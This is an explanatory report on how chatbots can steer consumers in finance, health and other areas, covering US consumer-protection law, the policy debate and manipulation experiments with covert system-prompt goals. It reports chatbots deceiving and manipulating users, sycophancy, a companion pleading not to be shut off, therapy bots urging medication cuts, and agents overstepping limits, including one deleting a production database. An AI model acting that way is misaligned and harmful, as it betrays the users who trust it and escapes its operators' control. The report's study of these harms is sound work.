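# Manipulative AI advice and companion chatbots: consumer harms in finance, health, education, housing and employment

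## How a chatbot can steer a consumer, and the legal tests that apply

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. People ask chatbots which loan to take, what a symptom might mean, whether a course is worth its fees, which flat to rent and how to reply to a job advert. Some people also talk to them for companionship. The companies that provide chatbots often stand to gain more from one answer than from another, and users normally cannot tell when this has affected the answer they receive.

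An early official warning came in May 2023 from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In *The Luring Test*, a post on the agency's business blog, Michael Atleson warned that firms might use chatbots in ways that, "deliberately or not", steer people into harmful decisions about finances, health, education, housing and employment. Steering here means shaping a chatbot's answers so that users tend towards a choice that someone else prefers. The phrase "deliberately or not" covers both a lender that instructs its chatbot to push an expensive loan and a firm that tunes a chatbot for sales, or for long conversations, and never checks what its advice leads users to do.

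Atleson was an attorney in the FTC's advertising division, and a staff blog post creates no legal duty. In March 2025, the agency removed all of the blog's posts from President Biden's term, more than 300 in total, according to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*. Hughes (2025), in *US FTC's guidance reappearing on website, COPPA enforcement emerges as priority*, found some of the guidance back the following month, though the items she listed concerned children's privacy, health-data breaches, cars and the cybersecurity of financial firms. The agency has probably restored *The Luring Test* too, since an indexed copy from the FTC's site dates from November 2025, but whether the page is still up is unconfirmed.

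### Who shapes the answer

Several parties can influence what a chatbot tells a user, although the user sees only one voice. One is the developer, which builds the underlying model. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the EFF* (2026), a filing to the FTC by three US digital-rights groups, describes two stages of training. The model first learns to match the patterns of its training text, which leaves it prone to odd behaviour and unfit for many useful tasks. In the second stage, post-training, the developer teaches it to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and maintain a core personality, partly by asking people which outputs they prefer and training the model towards those. Any bias introduced at this stage can pass into every product that runs on the model.

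The deployer offers the model to the public in a product. The deployer may be a bank, a clinic, a shop, a landlord, an app company or the developer itself. It directs the model mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally does not see. Much of a system prompt is harmless, such as the chatbot's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid, but the prompt can also give the chatbot a goal.

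*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), used the system prompt to give a model the covert goal of arguing for one side of a choice about finance, health or public policy. One version of the prompt also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. The other kept the covert goal but told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The model could shift what participants believed and did, by amounts that varied with the subject and the country. The study shows what a system prompt can do, but it gives no evidence of what any actual bank or clinic writes in one.

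A chatbot can also steer consumers through sponsored recommendations, which it makes, or makes more strongly, because a seller has a commercial tie with the chatbot's firm. Atleson compared these with advertising in search results, and wanted both to separate paid content clearly from unpaid content and to let people know when a commercial relationship lies behind a recommendation of a product or provider. The comparison is fair but limited, because a search page has a slot for the advertisement with room for a label, while in a chatbot's reply the advertisement can be half a sentence in the middle of ordinary advice.

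People consult advice chatbots for information or recommendations before making a decision. Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and users have a continuing relationship with them. That relationship gives a company another way to influence the user. A later FTC staff post, summarised by Culp, Harned and Rovai in *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*, warned firms against exploiting it for commercial gain, for instance by having a companion plead not to be turned off so that the user keeps paying for a subscription.

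The same chatbot can be both an adviser and a companion, and which role it plays depends as much on how people use it as on the type of product. Someone may ask a general-purpose assistant about a tax form in the morning and tell it about a divorce at night, and the user of a companion app may ask it whether to take a new job. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) invited comment on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that skew their systems' outputs without telling users. According to the law firm Steptoe, the agency noted that consumers have learned to trust AI systems with education, health, finance and personal relationships.

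### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Chatbots, like good advisers, can change people's minds without doing anything objectionable. The objection is to certain methods, and the terms for these come mostly from philosophy. Akbulut and colleagues draw on that literature and use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion, which many people would simply call persuasion, openly pursues its goal through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's own scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny, either by exploiting a known bias in how people think or by misrepresenting the information.

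In this scheme, deception is a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A nudge, by contrast, changes how the options are arranged but leaves all of them open. Coercion forcibly narrows the options.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which of two pension funds to choose. If the chatbot explains each fund's fees and argues that the cheaper one will leave her with more at retirement, it is persuading her. If it exploits her fear of having left things too late, so that she signs before comparing the funds, it is manipulating her. If it tells her that the more expensive fund has no fees, it is deceiving her. If it lists one fund first, or fills in that fund's name on the form and lets her change it, it is nudging her, which may or may not help her.

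A dark pattern is a design that tricks or pressures people into choices they did not intend. Familiar examples involve buttons and forms, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a dozen to end. Atleson noted that such designs are common in FTC cases, and mentioned financial offers, in-game purchases and attempts to cancel services. With a chatbot, the dark pattern can be in the conversation itself. Researchers have built a test for such patterns called DarkBench. Akbulut and colleagues say it covers, among other things, sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear) and tactics for keeping users in the conversation.

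Manipulation can do harm in two ways, and people who argue about chatbots often have only one of them in mind. Akbulut and colleagues call the first process harm. Manipulation always does this kind of harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm depends on two further things: the manipulation has to work, and the resulting belief or action has to be bad for the person. A chatbot that frightens a gambler into closing his betting account with an invented story has done him process harm and perhaps a good turn. An honest argument for an investment that later collapses is the reverse case, a bad outcome with no manipulation in it. (Akbulut and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of when rational persuasion causes harm.)

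The distinction between process harm and outcome harm matters for both measurement and law. A tester can look for process harm by counting manipulative cues in a chatbot's output, before anyone has lost anything. Showing outcome harm requires a real person who changed course and some standard of what would have been good for that person. Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The proxy is imperfect because a participant may have changed her mind for good reasons, and they acknowledge that honest and manipulative cues can both contribute to the measure. They also note that the European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, because it forbids subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. Atleson also emphasised outcomes when he wrote that manipulation can be unlawful when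 it leads people to act contrary to their intended goals.

### Why people trust a chatbot

People are easier to steer when they are off guard, and Atleson named two reasons why chatbot users may be. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too much because it seems neutral. A shopper who is skeptical of a salesman's claims about his own stock may not think to be skeptical of a chatbot, which has no visible commission. Chatbots make this worse by answering in confident language even when the content is fictional.

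The other is anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that are not human. Design can encourage it, even in small ways. Atleson's examples were a chatbot that refers to itself as "I" or uses emojis. He thought such features could easily lead people to believe that they were talking to something that understood them and was on their side. He called the result "unearned human trust" and described it as a built-in advantage that many commercial actors would like to use.

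People may trust a chatbot out of automation bias, because a machine seems to have no interests of its own, or out of anthropomorphism, because it seems like a friendly person. Although these reasons conflict, a chatbot can inspire both kinds of trust at once, which a human adviser rarely can. This may be why chatbots are such an unusual case. An advice chatbot that becomes more like a companion adds the second kind of trust to the first.

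How much people actually rely on chatbots is harder to say. The FTC's 2026 proposal cites an AI developer's figure that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, took this as evidence that consumers depend heavily on the systems. The figure does suggest that a steered answer would usually go unchecked. But it measures checking, and people have no reason to check a recipe or a birthday message. By itself, it does not show how often they check an answer about a mortgage, or how many of the answers they accepted were bad.

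### Deceptive, unfair, abusive

US law has no general offence of manipulating a consumer, so a complaint about a chatbot has to meet at least one of three tests. Two of the tests, deception and unfairness, come from Section 5 of the FTC Act and cover most kinds of business.

The FTC (1983) set out the test for deception in a policy statement that it still applies. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product or service.

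The agency can find a claim "likely to mislead" without identifying anyone it actually misled. It judges reasonableness from the standpoint of the people a firm is targeting, so a firm that targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill must consider how an ordinary member of that group would understand its message. But a firm is not responsible for every misreading. The statement borrows an example from an older case, of the few people who may think that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark. An omission is not always deceptive, even when the missing information would have been useful. An opinion can be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misstates its basis.

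The FTC looks at the overall impression, so fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A firm that deceives a buyer at the first contact may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims and omissions that significantly involve health or safety, and it has also treated information about cost as material. It considers materiality and injury to be the same thing, because people who would have chosen differently without the deception have been injured. The FTC does not have to add up anyone's losses to establish that injury.

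The unfairness test, as Atleson summarised it, has three parts. The injury to consumers, whether actual or likely, must be substantial. They must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and any benefits to them or to competition must not outweigh it. A firm can fail this test without making a false or misleading statement, but the burden of proving injury is heavier. Atleson added that a practice can be unlawful even if it harms only some customers, and even if those customers do not belong to a group that anti-discrimination law protects.

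The third test, abusiveness, applies only to consumer financial products and services, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that the statute names. The U.S. Code (2024) gives two routes to it, which the CFPB treats as separate prohibitions. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of the product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

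- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect his or her own interests in choosing or using the product
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in the consumer's interests.

This wording has no separate element of injury or falsehood. Of the three tests, it comes closest to the idea of process harm, and its clause on reliance comes closest to a duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put the interests of the person served ahead of one's own. But it applies only to finance. The FTC Act has no equivalent provision for a person who relies on a chatbot to choose a college or a flat.

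States have their own consumer-protection statutes, broadly similar to the federal ones, and state officials can enforce them regardless of what federal agencies do. According to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a Washington research and advocacy group, the broader AI laws that states such as Colorado, California and Utah have considered or enacted generally build on existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws.

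### Wrong, biased and steered answers

Chatbot advice can be wrong, biased or steered, and much of the argument about chatbots confuses these faults. Suppose someone asks where to put her savings. The answer is wrong if the chatbot misstates an account's interest rate. It is biased if the chatbot favours large national banks because its training text mentions them more often than small ones. It is steered if the chatbot puts a particular bank first because that bank is paying the deployer. A steered answer is hard to catch by checking facts because everything in it can be accurate, including the rate quoted for the paying bank.

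The FTC's 2026 proposal distinguishes unintended errors from deliberate design choices. Language models sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations, because of the limits of the technology. Under the proposal, these raise no Section 5 problem in themselves, although Consumer Finance Monitor notes that a firm that misrepresents how often they happen could still be deceiving people. The CFPB was stricter in 2023, when it warned financial firms that a chatbot's wrong answer may break the law wherever the law requires the information to be accurate. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the FTC's proposal as targeting a deliberate design decision to put some other objective ahead of accuracy without telling users. The firm also points out that the text is not a rule and creates no new obligations.

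Atleson wrote about commercial motives in 2023, but the FTC's 2026 announcement was about undisclosed ideological ones. The proposal's example is a developer that trains a model to correct for what the developer sees as historical injustices.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reject relying on the distinction between a biased answer and a steered one. They argue that individual facts in an output can be right or wrong, but a model's overall behaviour, like a search engine's ranking, cannot be accurate or inaccurate. Post-training always involves somebody's judgement about which answers are better. There is no "unaltered" model for a developer to return to, and so no neutral answer against which to measure distortion.

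This is a strong argument against any general standard of neutrality, but a much weaker one where money is concerned. Comparing the same chatbot's answers with and without the payment, or with and without the line in the system prompt, is enough to find out whether the payment changed the savings answer, so the test doesn't require a perfectly neutral chatbot. The three groups object to a federal judgement on viewpoints, but they would still let the FTC pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injury.

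A harder case is a company that trains its model on which conversations ended in a sale. The model might learn to favour the more expensive product even though no one instructed it to. Atleson's phrase "deliberately or not" covers that company, but a test that requires a deliberate decision to put something else ahead of accuracy might well not.

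## Three views of what consumers need

Few people defend companies that trick their customers through chatbots, but there is disagreement over what the law should do about the risk. Some officials think the existing ban on deceptive and unfair practices is enough if it is enforced. Consumer groups and a number of legal scholars want specific duties for chatbots that advise or befriend people, closer to those of a doctor or lawyer. Skeptics of regulation worry that intervention will do consumers more harm than good. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has argued both for relying on existing law and for restraint in regulating.

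### Enforcing the law that exists

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by, for example, running commands or sending messages.) People in Washington began to argue about who is responsible when an agent does something nobody wanted. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that Ferguson then gave the clearest statement on the subject from any administration official.

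At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC Chair Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he also promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. Some companies had claimed that a system slipped out of human control, but Ferguson said the audit trails (the logs of a system's instructions and actions) later showed it following instructions. According to *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026), his position is that giving software the power to act does not make the software responsible.

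Ferguson was talking about agents and security incidents, but the same reasoning applies to advice. If a lender's chatbot presses an expensive loan on a customer, the lender can't blame the chatbot any more than it could blame a brochure, because it chose the model, wrote the system prompt and released the product to the public.

The agency's staff started from the same premise in 2023, under a Democratic administration. Atleson treated a manipulative chatbot as a new way of doing what Section 5 already forbids. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said that year that existing laws had no exemption for AI.

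General law has practical advantages. It applies from the day a product appears, and the FTC does not first have to decide whether the product is an adviser, a companion or an agent. A statute that defines "companion chatbot" gives companies a reason to argue that their products fall outside the definition.

Consumer law also avoids a difficulty that other laws have with AI, which is the need to prove intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wanted lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted US law covers rogue agents, partly because of intent requirements. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, since the main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. The FTC, by contrast, can prove deception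 without showing that anyone meant to mislead. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that, under the agency's proposed statement on AI accuracy, the law is also the same whether the steering is for profit or for another reason.

Ferguson would consider new powers if product-liability and consumer-protection law proved insufficient, but he warned that even then Congress should not listen only to the established companies about how they would like to be regulated. Ten days earlier, he had said more bluntly that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulations while they seek exemptions from antitrust law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson called this his personal opinion.

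The comparison with a tool works best when somebody gave an instruction. It is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that learned from sales data to favour more expensive products. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke PocketOS's explicit safety rules but never exceeded the access it had. Brinsa concludes that a company should be responsible for the permissions it grants as well as the instructions it writes. By that reasoning, a shop that trains its chatbot on completed sales and never checks the advice could not defend itself by saying that nobody told the chatbot to oversell.

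At a congressional hearing in April, Ferguson conceded that Section 5 was "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy and urged Congress to keep working on a national privacy law, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). Privacy matters for chatbots because a company can tailor a pitch far more closely to a user who has told its chatbot her troubles.

One can also believe that existing law applies but is not enough. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Khan, now out of office, dismissed the AI companies' latest voluntary commitments and called self-regulation by big technology firms a "proven failure". IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026) adds that she wanted investigations and enforcement of existing laws, as well as new legislation.

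### Duties for chatbots that advise or befriend

Existing law can be enough only if agencies enforce it, and consumer groups doubt that they will. Ben Winters put their case to the Senate Committee on Aging in July 2026 in *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026). He directs AI and privacy work at the Consumer Federation of America, which represents nearly 250 consumer groups. He said that the Trump administration had gutted the CFPB and dropped cases worth an estimated $3.5 billion to consumers. He wants Congress to press the CFPB and the FTC to use their existing powers, but he also wants new rules because he thinks the products are built in a way that endangers the people who trust them.

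Much of his testimony is about criminals who use AI to run scams, which is a different problem from companies steering their own users. His main criticism of the companies is that their chatbots are sycophantic, which he attributes to the chatbots pursuing users' approval above all else. He also objects to how companies draw users back. Character.AI, which runs a companion app, emails users that "Therapy bot sent you a message", with a preview written to tempt them into replying. Meta lists its AI characters among a user's messages from friends and family.

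His group and the US PIRG Education Fund, another consumer organisation, tested five therapy chatbots on Character.AI. The chatbots at first discouraged the testers from abruptly stopping medication. Later in the conversations, these safeguards weakened, and chatbots encouraged the testers to cut their antidepressant dose and disregard their doctor. The testers were not patients, so the test doesn't show how many patients would follow such advice.

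Winters also told the committee about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree from New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious Meta chatbot, repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address and a door code. In March 2025 he packed a bag to meet it, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died three days later. In a lawsuit that Winters cites, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT coached him against going to hospital while he was developing blood clots in his lungs. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

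Several of these alarming cases would support enforcing existing law as much as they support new duties. A chatbot that claims to be a woman or a licensed therapist is making a false statement, which the ban on deception is meant to prevent. The separate argument for new duties concerns chatbots that say only true things but still give advice that serves the company at the user's expense.

Legal scholars worked on that problem before today's chatbots existed. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed an answer in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone with a legal obligation to act for another person's benefit. Balkin argued that lawyers, doctors and accountants have this obligation because their clients must reveal sensitive facts to get help, know much less than the professional, can't easily check the work, and rely on the professional's claim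 to be trustworthy. He thought many online companies stand in a similar position towards their users and should owe them duties as "information fiduciaries". These duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertising, but it could not invite people's trust and then use what they had revealed against them.

In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin extended the idea to companies that serve their customers through algorithms and AI. He warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person inside the program has good or bad intentions. He argued that the obligations fall on the people and companies behind the program. Ferguson's complaint about anthropomorphism is nearly the same, and Winters also wrote that only the companies could intend to mislead anyone. But Ferguson would hold the company only to the honesty and fair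 dealing that every seller owes a buyer, while Balkin would add loyalty.

Chatbots arguably fit the fiduciary pattern better than the social networks and search engines that Balkin had in mind. Someone who would type a few words about debt into a search engine may tell a chatbot the whole story, including the missed payments and the spouse who doesn't know about them, and the chatbot replies with advice addressed to her. She cannot read the system prompt or find out which answers the developer rewarded in training. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed that such systems be considered loyal to the degree that their designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible and put the user's interests first.

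Suppose a bank offers a chatbot as "your personal money guide". A customer asks where to keep her savings, and the chatbot accurately describes the bank's own accounts without mentioning that most competitors' accounts pay more. The FTC's deception policy does not treat every omission as deceptive, and the bank could argue that everyone expects a bank to talk about its own products. A duty of loyalty would require the bank either to call the chatbot a sales assistant or to have it give the advice a guide would give.

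The idea has critics on the left as well as the right. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. They argued that if the company earns its money by holding users' attention, this loyalty constantly conflicts with loyalty to users, and that a fiduciary label might make the business look respectable without changing it. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

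It is also hard to say what loyalty requires of a companion chatbot when its user is lonely. The user may sincerely want to talk for six hours a day. A flattering chatbot gives users what they ask for, so its fault looks more like a lack of care than disloyalty. Doctors owe their patients both care and loyalty, and advocates of chatbot duties probably need to argue for both too.

Winters's proposals are more piecemeal. He wants Congress to require that AI agents acting on a person's behalf be designed to act in that person's interest, which is effectively a duty of loyalty. For chatbots in general, he backs the People-First Chatbot Act, a House bill with specific rules, including a ban on using what people type to target advertising at them.

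### Holding back

People who favor going slowly on regulation want to compare a chatbot with the help a consumer would otherwise have had, which may be none. For example, a woman who gets a letter from a debt collector but can't afford a lawyer may ask a cousin, search the web or ignore the letter. A chatbot will explain the letter in seconds, at any hour, for little or no money. Its advice may seem careless compared with a good lawyer's but still be much better than no help.

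Liability for bad advice changes what companies are willing to offer. A firm may refuse questions about debt, reply with a warning and a phone number, or keep its full answers for paying customers. One terrible answer can be in the news for a week, but the people who lose out from these restrictions are hard to see because nobody sues over advice they never received.

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a loan. It saves 400 of them $100 each by explaining a fee, but steers another 100 into a worse loan that costs each of them $200. Together the users are $20,000 better off. A rule that drives the chatbot off the market would cost them that $20,000, while a rule that only stops the steering would double their gain to $40,000. The argument from access therefore counts heavily against rules that make advice disappear, but hardly at all against rules that only stop the steering.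 The people with the most to gain from cheap advice are also the easiest to steer, because they have no other adviser to tell them when the chatbot's answer is bad.

The unfairness test already calls for this kind of weighing, and the FTC's case against Rytr depended partly on it. Rytr sold more than 40 AI writing tools for as little as $9 a month. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", produced a product review from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive others, and of an unfair practice likely to fill the market with fake reviews. It alleged that the tool added specific details the user had never supplied. According to Rytr's records, some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the commissioners voted three to two to approve an order that barred it from selling any service for generating reviews.

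Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that Rytr itself had deceived nobody. The rule on supplying the means of deception goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that sold goods with false wool labels to shops that knew the labels were false. Ferguson accepted that a supplier is liable for a product whose only real use is deceit, or for false marketing material that others repeat. But he argued that if a product also has honest uses, the supplier is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, he said, the makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law. An honest customer could use Rytr's tool for a first draft, and the complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr had generated.

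More broadly, Ferguson thought aggressive AI regulation was "premature" because neither the technology's critics nor its enthusiasts really understood its potential, which he saw as a reason "to stay our hand". He also thought the theory threatened free speech, since an agency that could ban a tool for writing reviews could ban Microsoft Word on the same grounds. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Ferguson joined, Holyoak (2024) addressed the unfairness charge and warned the agency against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

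In December 2025, under chairman Ferguson, the agency voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to look for past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The commissioners found in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had not adequately alleged injury or likely injury, and had offered no evidence that harm outweighed benefits. They wrote that new tools benefit consumers, although people can use nearly any tool unlawfully as well as lawfully. Christopher Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency would target "fraud and tangible consumer harm". Winters called such reversals "corporate pardons".

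Ferguson has also asked for evidence about companion chatbots. In June 2026, he said that lawmakers needed empirical evidence to settle debates that revolve around anecdotes and high-profile incidents, and he offered the agency's own study of the industry, then still unpublished, as a possible source (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). Such a study addresses a fair complaint about the demand for proof, that companies hold the conversation records and outsiders cannot see them. But The Record's headline, *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*, shows the drawback of waiting, which is that somebody has to be harmed first.

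The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is more concerned with the burdens of regulation. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), by Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer, counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws across the United States, the vast majority of them state proposals. A company generally can't build fifty versions of one chatbot, so the rules of a large, strict state such as California can become the rules for everyone. Purnell and Thierer argue that this especially discourages smaller firms and startups. If they are right, new duties could leave consumers with fewer chatbots to choose from and more dependent on the biggest providers.

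They also object that Section 5 is no "blank check" for policing the output of algorithms, and that an official who decides which chatbot answers are distorted is judging speech, whatever the official's politics. Balkin's partial reply was that a lawyer's advice also consists of words, and the state can still punish a lawyer who betrays a client with it. But this reply depends on treating the chatbot company as the user's adviser, which someone who rejects the duty of loyalty has no reason to accept.

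Purnell and Thierer of R Street would let states enforce their general laws against fraud and consumer harm, but they oppose separate rules for how companies design, train and deploy AI models.

### How Ferguson holds both positions

Ferguson gave his warning about agents two years to the day after his Rytr dissent, in which he had already explained how the two positions fit together. In a footnote to the dissent, he supported a case the agency brought that same day against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI "robot lawyer" could do. He wrote that people who use AI to "lie, cheat, and steal" deserve the same treatment as people who do so with quill and parchment. He added that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI, but if the ordinary ban on deception covered some AI conduct, "so be it". *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports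 that he told Congress much the same in April 2026, promising to act against AI-related deception and fraud while arguing that the agency should not oversee the technology as a whole.

So a company is liable for what it does with AI, but not for what a stranger does with a general-purpose tool it sold. If a bank instructs its chatbot to hide a fee, the bank is liable. The developer that supplied the underlying model is in roughly Rytr's position, and is not liable unless it knew or had reason to know what the bank was doing. A developer that steers people through its own chatbot is liable, as the bank is. Rytr was accused of helping its users deceive other people, whereas the victim of a steered answer is the chatbot's own user, so the dissent's reasoning is of little use to a company that steers.

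Brinsa reads the two positions as consistent. Zweifel-Keegan sees more of a change, because Ferguson wanted to give the industry space as a commissioner and now chairs an agency that has reportedly opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Both readings can be right, because Ferguson kept the same legal position but changed his view of the timing after a break-in, as one would expect from someone who wants to see harm before he acts.

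The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy is harder to reconcile with the dissent. It would involve the agency in developers' choices about how to train a model, which is close to a power that Ferguson once said Congress had not given it. R Street opposes the statement because it invites the government to police speech, and Winters also opposes it because he sees the agency doing political work instead of protecting the public.

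### Where the views part

Ferguson, Winters and R Street would all let officials sue a company that lies to its customers through a chatbot. They disagree partly about values. Mufarrige's "tangible consumer harm" means outcome harm, and anyone who also gives weight to process harm has less reason to wait for loss figures. Most of the dispute, however, is about questions that evidence could help answer.

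- How strongly can a chatbot move a choice? If it has about the pull of a good advertisement, the ordinary law of selling should cope. A much stronger influence that users fail to notice would favour a duty of loyalty, because people cannot protect themselves from it by being careful.
- Do companies actually steer people this way? Advocates of new duties reason largely from incentives and from tests of a few products.
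- What harm has followed in finance, health, education, housing and employment? An overpriced loan comes with a figure attached. A poorly chosen degree may take ten years to regret, and even then it is hard to say what the chatbot contributed. A demand for proof of harm therefore protects companies most where harm is hardest to measure.
- Does present law reach an answer that is accurate and still serves the company? If it does, a new duty of loyalty would add little. If it reaches only false statements and misleading omissions, better enforcement will not close the gap.
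- Would new rules stop the steering and leave the useful advice in place? The case for holding back is strong if companies would respond by refusing to answer, and much weaker if they would simply stop taking the seller's side.

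## How far a chatbot can move a choice, and whether people notice

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how strongly a chatbot can steer people towards a choice. In each, the researchers told a chatbot which choice to promote, then compared its users with people who had a search page, a neutral chatbot or a set of written arguments. The results show what chatbots can do when told to steer people, but not whether companies give them such instructions.

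### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, and people choosing without any influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

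Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it looked up books five at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In its mildest version, it showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In another, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.

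Two weeks later the researchers ran two more versions with new participants. In one, they added "Sponsored" labels and warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books. In the other, they told the chatbot to persuade without letting the user notice. The table gives the results per 1,000 shoppers.

| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book, per 1,000 | Increase over search |
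|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 224 | – |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 268 | 44 |
| Chatbot that persuades | 612 | 388 |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 555 | 331 |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 407 | 183 |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the extra 44 shoppers could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, moving 344 more shoppers in every 1,000 to a sponsored book than the same chatbot did by listing those books first. The five models did not differ significantly, so the ability does not seem limited to one developer's product.

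Salvi and colleagues then offered people $1 in exchange for the book they had chosen, to test how much they wanted it. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had produced real conviction, reasoning that people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money.

That conclusion is a little too strong. In every version, about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average, so most people did not care much about any of them. The chatbot also only suggested books that matched the reader's request. Someone it steered from one historical novel to another lost very little, and we can't infer from her willingness to keep the book how she would feel about being steered to a loan.

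Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions and by 3.2 points in the version where the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. It barely changed among people who used the search page. A 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book now gave it up, while the rest kept it despite knowing that someone had tried to influence their choice.

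### Choices with more at stake

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of 233 participants three invented situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants made purchasing decisions: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a place to buy clothes online. Others dealt with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The harmful purchases included a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the buyer's budget, and one with a low upfront price that also required a subscription.

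Participants rated the four options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral version was instructed to serve the user. A manipulative version had a hidden goal and a points system. It earned 100 points for getting the user to favour one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

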